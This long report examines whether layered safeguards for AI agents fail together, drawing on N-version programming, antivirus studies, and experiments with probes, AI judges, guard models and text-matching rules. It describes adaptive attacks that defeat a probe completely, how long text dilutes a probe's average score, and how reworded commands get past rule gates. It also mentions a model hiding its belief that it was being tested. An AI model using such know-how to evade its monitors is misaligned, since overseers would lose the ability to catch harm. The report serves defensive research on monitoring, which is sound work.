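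Another objection is that this task may be close to a worst case. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the launch decision joins many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition has no effect on the result if another condition is true. Errors therefore show up only when the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every program. Programs can then fail together even if their internal errors are unrelated. But NASA's task had little of this structure, and Bishop reports that voting among three of the NASA programs still reduced the average failure rate only about fourfold.

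The dispute was about whether the programs failed independently, not whether extra programs help. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%.

### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five AI coding agents running 23 models between them. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs. More than half of these programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

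The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. A less common problem arose because the specification was ambiguous about angles and allowed two formulas that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different answers in close cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson had concluded that ambiguity in this same specification caused none of the shared faults in their experiment.

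Ron and colleagues then simulated voting for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of groups never failed. The benefit was more uneven than it looks from these averages. One program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two correct programs can always outvote it. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed nearly all the failures that only one program had, but it gave no protection when two of the three programs had made the same mistake.

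Layered safeguards tolerate shared mistakes better than majority voting does, because a third layer can still block an action that two others wrongly allow. The voting results therefore understate what a third, different layer could add.

### Which kinds of diversity helped

Programs written in different languages or by different coding agents often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages, where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of 158 pairs from different agents.

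*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers used three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated voting among the rest. A program or voting group counted as correct on a problem only if it passed every remaining test. The average success rate rose from 88% for one program to 91% for a group of five, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently.

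| What the five programs shared or varied | Share of the possible gain if all five were the same | Share if they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Type of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. The choice of models also mattered, and two with weakly correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain in groups of five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. Weak programs can outvote a strong one, which cannot happen in a stack of safeguards.

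Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. One problem asked whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared an underlying fault, which was relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignoring its layout. Two safeguard layers could likewise look diverse on one set of tests and still share a weakness that another set would expose. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits a problem allowed. On those inputs, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs.

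The twelve models did not include the largest systems then available, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. The stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests. That is a reason to use a different model for a second AI monitor instead of running the first one again with a new prompt. Contest problems have precise specifications and a single correct answer, and Nogueira and colleagues expect even less independence in ordinary software, where requirements are vaguer.

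### Antivirus products on the same malware

Antivirus products resemble a stack of safeguards more closely than voting programs do, because different companies build them and any one product is enough to stop a malicious file. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) tested 32 products on 1,599 malicious programs that decoy computers had collected from real attacks in 2008. They sent each sample to the products daily for up to 30 days. In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) ran a similar study with 42 products and 922 samples collected in August 2012. Both groups excluded products that missed more than 10% of submissions, so that very weak products would not exaggerate the benefit of adding another product.

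| Result | 2008 samples | 2012 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the comparison | 26 | 35 |
| Single products that caught everything | none | none |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | under 24% |
| Most products that missed the same sample on one day | 14 | 31 |

The gains were large in both studies. In the 2008 data, the worst pair missed less than 1% of submissions, while the worst single product missed more than 1%. The last row of the table shows how much the misses still overlapped. If each of the 26 products had missed 10% of submissions, more than any of them actually did, and their misses had been independent, the chance of 14 products missing the same sample on the same day at any point in the study would have been about 0.1%.

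These products recognised malware by signatures, patterns that vendors write after they learn about a threat. The products missed some samples because vendors had not yet written signatures for them. They missed others that they had caught before, possibly because a vendor had deleted or rewritten a signature. Vendors also responded at different speeds, so someone using several products was at risk only until the fastest vendor acted.

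AI monitors trained on past incidents could have a similar problem with a new kind of harmful action, even if they come from different vendors, whereas a network allowlist does not need an example of the attack.

The studies tested only the signature component of each product, which usually works alongside other detection methods. They also included no harmless files, so they could not measure how many false alarms a combination would cause. VirusTotal, the service that ran the products, shared the submitted samples with all the vendors. The experiment may therefore have improved the products, and it gave the vendors a common source of information.

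### The specification as a common cause

Programmers who work separately still work from the same specification. In his 1995 review, Bishop identifies the specification as the main source of shared faults in the early N-version experiments. In one experiment on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the specification faults, leaving 18 faults, 10 of which came from the specification.

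In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor-protection programs. When researchers ran the programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five faults affected only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two affected two programs each. A flawed specification can therefore make programs fail together, but it doesn't always.

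In the running example, the guard model and the policy engine share the company's policy text in the same way. If the company also writes its tests from that text, the tests will probably have the same gaps as the text, and both layers will pass. Ghanem points out more generally that an error in the specification can pass every check of the software against that specification.

A better specification can help a great deal. In a later flight-control experiment, coordinators sent every correction to all the teams and checked that each team had acted on it. Bishop reports that no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. Voting among three programs was about 13 times as reliable as using one, even with the versions that had passed only the first of two acceptance tests.

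Another approach is to give each team its own specification. Bishop warns that the specifications may then require different things, which is a serious problem for programs that are supposed to give identical answers. Such differences matter less for safeguards, because each layer can block an action without the others agreeing. A short list of forbidden actions could serve as a second specification, provided the people who write it did not also write the policy text.

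### Random tests and deliberate attacks

None of these experiments measures how often AI monitors would fail together against an adversary. In the launch experiment with coding agents, even the worst groups of three failed on only 419 of a million random inputs. But someone who knew about the circle mistake could choose three points that trigger it, and any group in which two programs shared the mistake would then fail every time. The antivirus samples came from real attackers, but the collection was fixed, so nobody was changing the malware to evade a particular pair of products.

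The launch programs also received only numbers. None of the million random radar inputs resembled the false claim of administrator approval in Ray's tests, so the programs' low rate of joint failure is no evidence that two judges would both resist the same persuasive sentence.

These studies also combined only layers of the same kind, either programs with programs or signature detectors with signature detectors. They support choosing a different model for a second monitor, but they cannot show whether a fixed rule would share fewer failures with the first monitor.

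## Experiments on panels and stacks of AI monitors

Unlike a signature detector, which looks for previously recorded patterns, an AI monitor has to estimate whether an unfamiliar action is harmful. Different kinds of monitor base that estimate on different evidence, which is the main reason to hope they will miss different harmful actions.

### How each kind of monitor reaches a verdict

An AI judge needs no training for the task. Software puts the proposed action into a prompt that describes what counts as harmful, then extracts a decision from the model's reply. A guard model also processes text, but its developers train it on labelled examples, so much of its policy is stored in its weights. It usually returns a fixed category, such as "safe" or a type of harm.

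A probe works on the monitored model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes a text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that developers train to recognise harmful requests from those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the simplest version, a linear probe, by the formula

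score = (w·x1 + w·x2 + … + w·xn) / n

Here x1 to xn are the activations of the n tokens, and w is a list of learned weights. Each product w·x is one token's score, and the probe raises an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold.

A probe that averages its scores across all tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 10 each and every ordinary token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a request of 40 tokens but −0.98 in a document of 10,000 tokens, so a probe with a threshold of 0 misses the passage in the document. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. They improved the results by using the highest token scores instead of the average.

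A probe costs very little to run because it uses activations that the monitored model already computes. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues built recognised requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as judges based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

An anomaly detector monitoring a coding agent might learn how often each command normally follows another and flag improbable sequences. It needs no examples of harm, so it can detect kinds of harm that nobody has labelled. But it misses harm that looks ordinary, and it flags unfamiliar but harmless activity, such as an agent's first day on a new project.

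### Ten harmful actions in a million

At stricter settings, any of these monitors will catch more harm but also raise more false alarms. When harm is rare, false alarms soon outnumber real ones. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it produces nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. If each alert takes a person five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 84 hours of work a day. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 harmless actions.

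The company could add a second monitor with the same rates. If the two monitors' errors are unrelated and either can raise an alert, they catch 9.9 of the ten harmful actions but produce about 2,000 false alerts a day. If both must agree, they catch 8.1 harmful actions and produce one false alert a day. That low false-alert count depends on the monitors' false alarms being unrelated, but a legitimate security test that resembles an attack could easily fool both. If their false alarms had a correlation (phi) of 0.4, the pair would still produce about 400 a day.

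Another response is a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute selects cases for one that needs more. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) attributes this arrangement to the compute required to run a second language model over everything. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that allows requests a probe scores low, flags those it scores high, and sends only the rest to a judge.

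If the probe gives a harmful request a low score, the judge never reads it, so the company has only one chance to catch it. The cascade's miss rate therefore cannot fall below the share of harmful requests that the probe scores low, however good the judge is.

### Why monitors from different vendors might share blind spots

Ghanem's six dimensions of shared origin describe AI systems that write, defend and test software, but the dimensions also apply to pairs of monitors with little change. The table adapts the effects and checks that Ghanem lists.

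| What two monitors share | Possible common blind spot | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | both treat the same flawed code as normal, or learned from the same poisoned examples | plant marked examples in public sources and look for their effects |
| Model lineage | an input that fools one also fools the other | compare their mistakes on the same known cases |
| Training procedure and vendor | both favour text written by their own family of models | hide which model wrote the text |
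| Toolchain and prompts | one planted instruction or wrong setting affects both | plant harmless test instructions |
| Verification method | both rely on learned patterns | measure joint misses for each type of harm |
| Standard they check against | both allow whatever the policy omits | have the policy's owner review it |

Several of these remain even when the monitors come from different vendors. Models from different companies typically learn from much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had vulnerabilities, and the models differed little and made broadly the same errors. The analysis covered writing code rather than monitoring it, but a monitor that has learned from the same material may accept the same errors as normal.

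A probe and a judge can also get their judgments from the same language model, even though the probe reads activations and the judge reads text. The monitors in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* learn from examples that a language model has labelled. If the labelling model marks some type of harmful request as safe, the probe will learn the same mistake. If a company then uses the labelling model as its judge, both monitors will miss those requests.

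Two studies from 2025 began to measure shared errors directly. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues devised a measure of how often models make the same mistakes. It adjusts for agreement by chance, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. According to Ghanem, Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and they argued that this undermines using models to oversee other models.

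*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues) compared more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the wrong answers on a four-option test would agree only a third of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the 60% result as a starting point. The result suggests that the models go wrong in similar ways, but it can't be converted into a joint miss rate, which is how often both are wrong and is what matters for a stack. A safeguard can only allow or block, so two that are both wrong always give the same answer.

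### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli measured this for nine judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer.

Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average phi between two judges was 0.39. The nine judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes by Kish's formula. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the judges wrongly saw a contradiction. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the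 same individual errors would have reached about 94%.

Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9%), whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such pairs. A company that lets an action proceed without human review because all its monitors agree could face the same problem.

The extra judges look more useful in a stack, where one correct judge can be enough. If each error in Kohli's data were a missed harmful action, the best judge alone would miss 28% of harmful actions, and all nine together would miss 5.1%. If their errors were independent, all nine would miss only about one harmful action in 25,000. On Yang's measure, the nine judges would count as 2.6 equivalent layers.

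Using judges from different companies made little difference. Two judges from the same company had a phi of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most correlated pairs of judges each combined different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest phi, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and gave 1.94 effective votes.

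Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may only be a minority opinion. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Small groups of human labels from the same data had roughly four to six.

Neither this task nor Kohli's second task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, involved monitoring, and nobody was trying to fool the judges. But the correlation is similar to the phi of about 0.44 implied by the misses of Yang's two judges on harmful actions.

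### Seven safeguards and three meanings of joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack against an adversary that adapts to it. They surrounded Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot from 2023, with seven safeguards and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were:

- a guard model that checks both the request and the answer;
- two probes, one reading activations from early in the model's computation and one from the middle;
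- a filter that flags text the chatbot finds improbable;
- a simple statistical check for odd text, which uses no model;
- a standing instruction that encourages the chatbot to refuse;
- a program that has the chatbot answer several altered copies of the request and follows the majority.

They chose a weakly protected chatbot on purpose, since nobody can measure how safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail.

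When there is an adversary, safeguards can "fail together" in three senses. The attacker may be able to get the same harmful behaviours past each safeguard separately, using different wording for each. Two safeguards may both miss the same input, which is the case the joint miss rate formula describes. Or the attacker may get a request through the assembled stack.

None of these can substitute for the others. Suppose one wording of a request gets past the guard model and another gets past a probe. Both safeguards are vulnerable to that request, but each might have stopped the wording that got past the other. The attacker would then need a third wording that gets past both, and might still find one.

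Alotaibi and Ahmed needed a baseline for the first quantity, because an attack tends to succeed on the same requests regardless of the safeguards in place. They ran the attack three times with no safeguards and found an average phi of 0.620 between runs. They then attacked each safeguard separately. The fifteen pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model had a phi between 0.488 and 0.646. Five of these pairs exceeded the baseline, but by at most 0.026, which is far too little to distinguish from chance.

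Most of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, the average phi of those fifteen pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In Kohli's study, difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. But the two studies measured difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among people, which may be a poor guide to which cases are hard for models, while Alotaibi and Ahmed used how often the unprotected chatbot complied.

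The safeguards still tended to fail on the same requests. The phi for these pairs was close to 0.620, whereas independent failures would give a phi of 0. If two safeguards each let 74% of requests through, a phi of 0.620 means that both let through the same 67% of requests, compared with 55% under independence. The experiment found no additional correlation attributable to the safeguards' designs, but it could have missed a moderate amount because the typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. Joint misses do the same damage to a company that relies on the stack whether they come from similar designs or from hard cases.

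The test itself can also create correlation. In an earlier version of the study, separate runs used the same sequence of random numbers, so two safeguards that did nothing could face the same attack. The revised experiment gives each run its own sequence.

Phi is far lower for the pairs that include the guard model, between 0.014 and 0.110, but a low phi doesn't always mean that two monitors fail independently. The guard model let through only 3% of requests, while the filter for improbable text let through 72%. With miss rates that far apart, phi can't exceed about 0.11, and the measured value for this pair was 0.110. The filter therefore stopped almost nothing that the guard model missed.

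### Joint failure on the same text

For the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack texts. The guard model blocked 786 of them. The improbable-text filter and the early probe blocked none, so each gave the same results as having no safeguard at all. The phi between them was exactly 1 for that reason, not because they shared a subtle blind spot. The researchers recommend always including a run without safeguards, which makes such cases obvious.

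A safeguard can also block many attacks while adding little protection. On Llama-2, a second chatbot that refuses harmful requests more readily, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 texts. But most of those texts would have failed anyway, so the outcomes were almost the same as without the probe (phi of 0.965). A company that judges a monitor by how many attacks it blocks could therefore greatly overestimate how much protection it adds.

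### The assembled stack

For the third quantity, the researchers attacked several safeguards running together. All seven let through 2.3% of requests, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, but these numbers are too small to show whether the other six helped. The six without the guard model let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone and 47% predicted by combining their separate test results. They also attacked four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

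Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards, but chance variation in the attacks may explain part of it. Each attack on the unprotected chatbot succeeded on about 74% of requests, and with a phi of 0.620, two separate attacks would both succeed on only about 67%. The predictions for three of the four pairs were 65% to 67%, about what separate tests of two safeguards with no effect would give. When the researchers attacked those pairs as assembled, only one attack had to succeed on each request, and the attacks succeeded on 72% to 76% of requests. Either way, testing the safeguards separately made the stack look better than it was.

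The researchers repeated the experiment with a second attack family, which worked differently and tried about one-thirtieth as many candidate texts. This changed which safeguards appeared useful.

| Safeguard | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
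| Majority of altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Odd-text check | 74% | 24% | 8% |

The guard model cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but the second attack's only from 22% to 19%. The instruction to refuse did nothing against the first attack but cut the second one's success rate to 7%. A company that saw only the first attack's results might therefore keep the guard model and discard everything else. Using the guard model and the instruction together might protect against both attacks, but the researchers did not include this combination among the four pairs they attacked. The instruction also made the chatbot refuse 39% of harmless requests.

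The second attack led to the same conclusion about correlation, as no pair clearly exceeded its lower baseline of 0.296. On Llama-2, the attack seldom succeeded, so the baseline ranged from 0.171 to 0.504 across three comparisons. The method works best on weak defences, so it is hard to use on the stacks that companies most want to measure.

False refusals also increased when the safeguards ran together. If the stack had refused only the requests that at least one safeguard refused alone, it would have refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests. It refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change how the chatbot generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

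These harmless requests were meant to resemble harmful ones, so everyday traffic would probably be wrongly flagged less often. But a monitor's false-alarm rate can rise when the kind of traffic changes. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe to flag 1% of ordinary instructions, and it flagged 26% of the harmless requests in the test. In the base-rate example, a similar increase would raise false alerts from 1,000 a day to 26,000.

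### Monitors that read text beside monitors that read activations

The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 original harmful requests but none of the 300 texts that the first attack produced against it. The guard model blocked at least 96% of each set. An attack can therefore defeat one kind of monitor completely and leave another almost unaffected. Against this attack, the pair was no safer than the guard model alone.

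Ordinary errors may overlap less. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, a cascade that sent 8% of requests to a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge made fewer errors than either the probe or the judge alone, though the margins of error were wide. This could happen only if the two monitors made some different mistakes. The researchers also found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

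A spelling mistake can make a probe fail without any attacker. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo can sharply change the activations at one token while the model's answer stays fluent, so a probe that reads only that token can fail. The disturbance fades within a few tokens, and reading the activations slightly later largely avoids the problem. A judge that reads the text would probably not fail on the same typo, so this is a plausible example of an error that the two kinds of monitor do not share.

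Anthropic has evidence from deployment that a monitor can be useful even when it shares a model with the system it monitors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI judge flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has also detected large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

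That finding shows that the self-assessment and the other methods sometimes miss different things. It doesn't provide a joint miss rate, because the comparison includes only conversations that the stronger judge had already flagged, so harm that both the judge and the self-assessment overlooked would not appear in the figures. The self-assessment could also fail together with the agent it assesses, since anything that distorts the model's view of a conversation could distort its assessment too.

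The strongest reason to combine text and activations is that some reasoning never appears in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in writing and another to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The reconstruction can be accurate only if the description carries information about what the model was computing. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so, which a second judge could not have detected from the same transcript.

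The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Both copies also start from the model under study, so the tool shares a lineage with the system it monitors.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic considers tools that inspect a model's activations more urgent than before. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write out less of their reasoning, all monitors that depend on text lose the same evidence at once, whichever company built them. The work Lindsey calls urgent includes improving and evaluating the activation tools as well as deploying them.

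## Experiments that pair fixed rules with AI judges

AI judges tend to miss the same harmful actions, even when the judges come from different companies. Fixed rules might miss different ones, and designers sometimes assume they do. For example, an illustrative calculation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the layers' miss rates as if the layers failed independently.

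Yang tested that assumption in October 2026 on a stack of one rule layer and four AI judges.

### Five layers and 1,119 actions

Each test item was an action that an agent might propose, such as a shell command or a change to a cloud account. The correct answer was to block 560 of the 1,119 actions, allow 379, and only give a warning for 180. Yang used the 560 to count misses and the 379 to count false alarms, and left out the 180.

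The rule layer checked each action against 174 text patterns. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). They saw each action but not its human-written description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the correct answer. On one collection of actions, an additional judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek missed seven harmful actions when it didn't see the descriptions and none when it did.

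The actions came from three collections, and the rule engine's developers had used two of them to improve the rules.

| Collection | Actions to block | Earlier use | Share the rules missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 129 | tuning the rules | 6.2% |
| Independent | 344 | finding and adding missing rules | 6.1% |
| External | 87 | none | 52.9% |

Yang also built the rule engine, as part of a project called AgentTrust. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), the project's first report, the software is open source and a commercial licence is available on request. Yang may therefore have an interest in the rules doing well, and 84% of the harmful actions came from the two collections that had helped shape the rules. However, Yang published every layer's verdicts and listed seven conclusions withdrawn during the analysis. A person outside the project also relabelled the external collection without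 seeing the original labels. Yang kept only the actions on which both sets of labels agreed, which probably made that collection less ambiguous than real traffic.

### Two pairs with similar miss rates

The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did (7 actions). Haiku also missed 10.5%, but 5.2% of the actions (29) got past both Haiku and Opus, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Replacing Haiku with the rules therefore removed about three-quarters of the joint misses, even though the rules were slightly less accurate than Haiku.

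Those figures count a referral to a human reviewer as a catch. Yang repeated the analysis counting referrals as misses, because a referral that nobody reads doesn't stop anything.

| Stack, with referrals as misses | Harmful actions that every layer missed | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges (three pairs) | 35 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge (three pairs) | 27 to 32 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
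| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The correlation was statistically significant for every pair of judges (median phi 0.43) and for none of the pairs that included the rules (median phi 0.01). On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the judge pairs scored between 0.08 and 0.33, and the pairs that included the rules scored between 0.86 and 1.10. On this scoring, the rules and any one judge together missed fewer actions than all four judges together.

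Choosing a judge from another vendor made little difference. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than all-Claude pairs, but Yang had no record of the exact version or full prompt behind GPT-5.5's verdicts. Yang had complete records for the DeepSeek judge, and its pairs with the other four judges scored 1.26 to 1.34, about the same as pairs of Claude models. Its pair with GPT-5.5 scored 1.26, the bottom of that range.

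Rules and judges may differ partly because disguised commands affect them differently. Yang found that two judges failed together less often on encoded or indirect commands than on plain ones, although the disguised commands produced at most three joint misses. Disguised commands fool text-matching rules much more easily. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) rewrote dangerous commands in many forms, for example by giving the same file path in a different notation. A text-matching gate let through 43.6% of the 117 rewritten commands that could run. Jing didn't test rules and models together, but argues that they have complementary weaknesses, since a model can recognise a reworded command but can also be fooled by a false claim of authorisation.

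Rules and judges can still share false alarms. Yang's rules and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. They flagged six of the same actions, compared with about one expected by chance. All six resembled data theft or network probing. The other judges shared no more than one false alarm with the rules.

### Why the results fall short of independence

A study with too few joint misses can fail to detect a correlation. Yang therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a correlation of a given size. The main test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action when the rules miss it, divided by the odds that the judge misses an action when the rules catch it. A ratio of 1 means the misses are unrelated.

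A pair passed the test only if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely between 0.5 and 2. After correction for running several tests, no pair of rules and judge passed. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.02, which is compatible with anything from a tendency to miss different actions to a strong tendency to miss the same ones. Three of the four pairs had so little data that they would have failed even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1.

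A second test required only that phi be below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, which often fail together (odds ratio 8.5). Yang had planned to reject the test if this happened, and did so.

Pooling the three collections may also have hidden a weak link between rules and judges. Across all 560 harmful actions, counting referrals as catches, the odds ratios for pairs of a rule set and a judge ranged from 0.72 to 2.19. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same collection, the ratios rose to between 1.74 and 3.96. Each of these could be due to chance, and they are far below the 7 to 43 for pairs of judges. But all four are above 1, which suggests that some actions are hard for both rules and judges to catch.

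Yang ran the rules and three Claude judges on risky shell scripts from RedCode-Exec, another team's public benchmark, and found a similar pattern in the 558 scripts that every judge had assessed. When referrals are counted as misses, the rules missed 77% of these scripts and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, roughly midway on the scale from overlap to independence, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, closer to overlap.

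Shared difficulty accounted for most of the rule-judge pairs' excess joint misses on that benchmark, between 76% and 91% when referrals count as catches. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for separately written programs, and it can evidently make a text pattern and a language model miss the same cases too. RedCode-Exec is the only collection in the study from outside the AgentTrust project, so its weaker result deserves more weight than its size suggests. That result still supports ranking rule-judge pairs above pairs of judges, but not the claim that a rule and a judge are worth two full layers.

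The same kind of analysis could not fully explain why judges fail together. In the main collections, Yang attributed 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on the measure of difficulty used. The rest might come from similar training or from kinds of difficulty that the measure missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same ambiguity in their stack of chatbot safeguards.

### An independent layer can add little

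Rules can be independent of an AI judge simply because their alarms are close to random. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail with 847 text-matching rules on records of coding agents, some of which eventually did something harmful. The rules raised an alarm in 86% of the harmful runs, but more than three-quarters of the alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong, and their timing was no better than random. An evaluation of layered safeguards that recorded only whether an alarm sounded during each run would count such rules as catching harm that a judge had missed.

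Rules can also miss too much even when they are independent of the judge. In the external collection, which covers cloud accounts, databases and software-release systems, Yang's rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions. Even if those misses were independent of the judge's, the rules would have let through about half of the harmful actions the judge missed.

Yang tested whether more rules would help by adding a pack of patterns for cloud services. To measure what an added layer contributes, Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges, counted the harmful actions that the group missed and the new layer caught, and summed the counts. The same action can count more than once because more than one group may miss it.

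| Added layer | Miss rate alone | New catches with referrals as misses | New catches with referrals as catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The miss rates in the table count referrals as misses. The cloud pack reduced the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, but all four judges had already blocked every harmful action that it newly blocked in the external collection, so the stack caught nothing new. The pack also made the rules look less independent. Their score with Opus on that collection fell from 2.05 to 1.88 equivalent layers because the pack removed only misses that Opus did not share.

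One rule pack is not enough to prove that new rules are always redundant, but it shows that a layer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value in a stack. The list of 50 patterns is further evidence of this, since it missed six out of seven harmful actions but still caught a few that three judges had let through.

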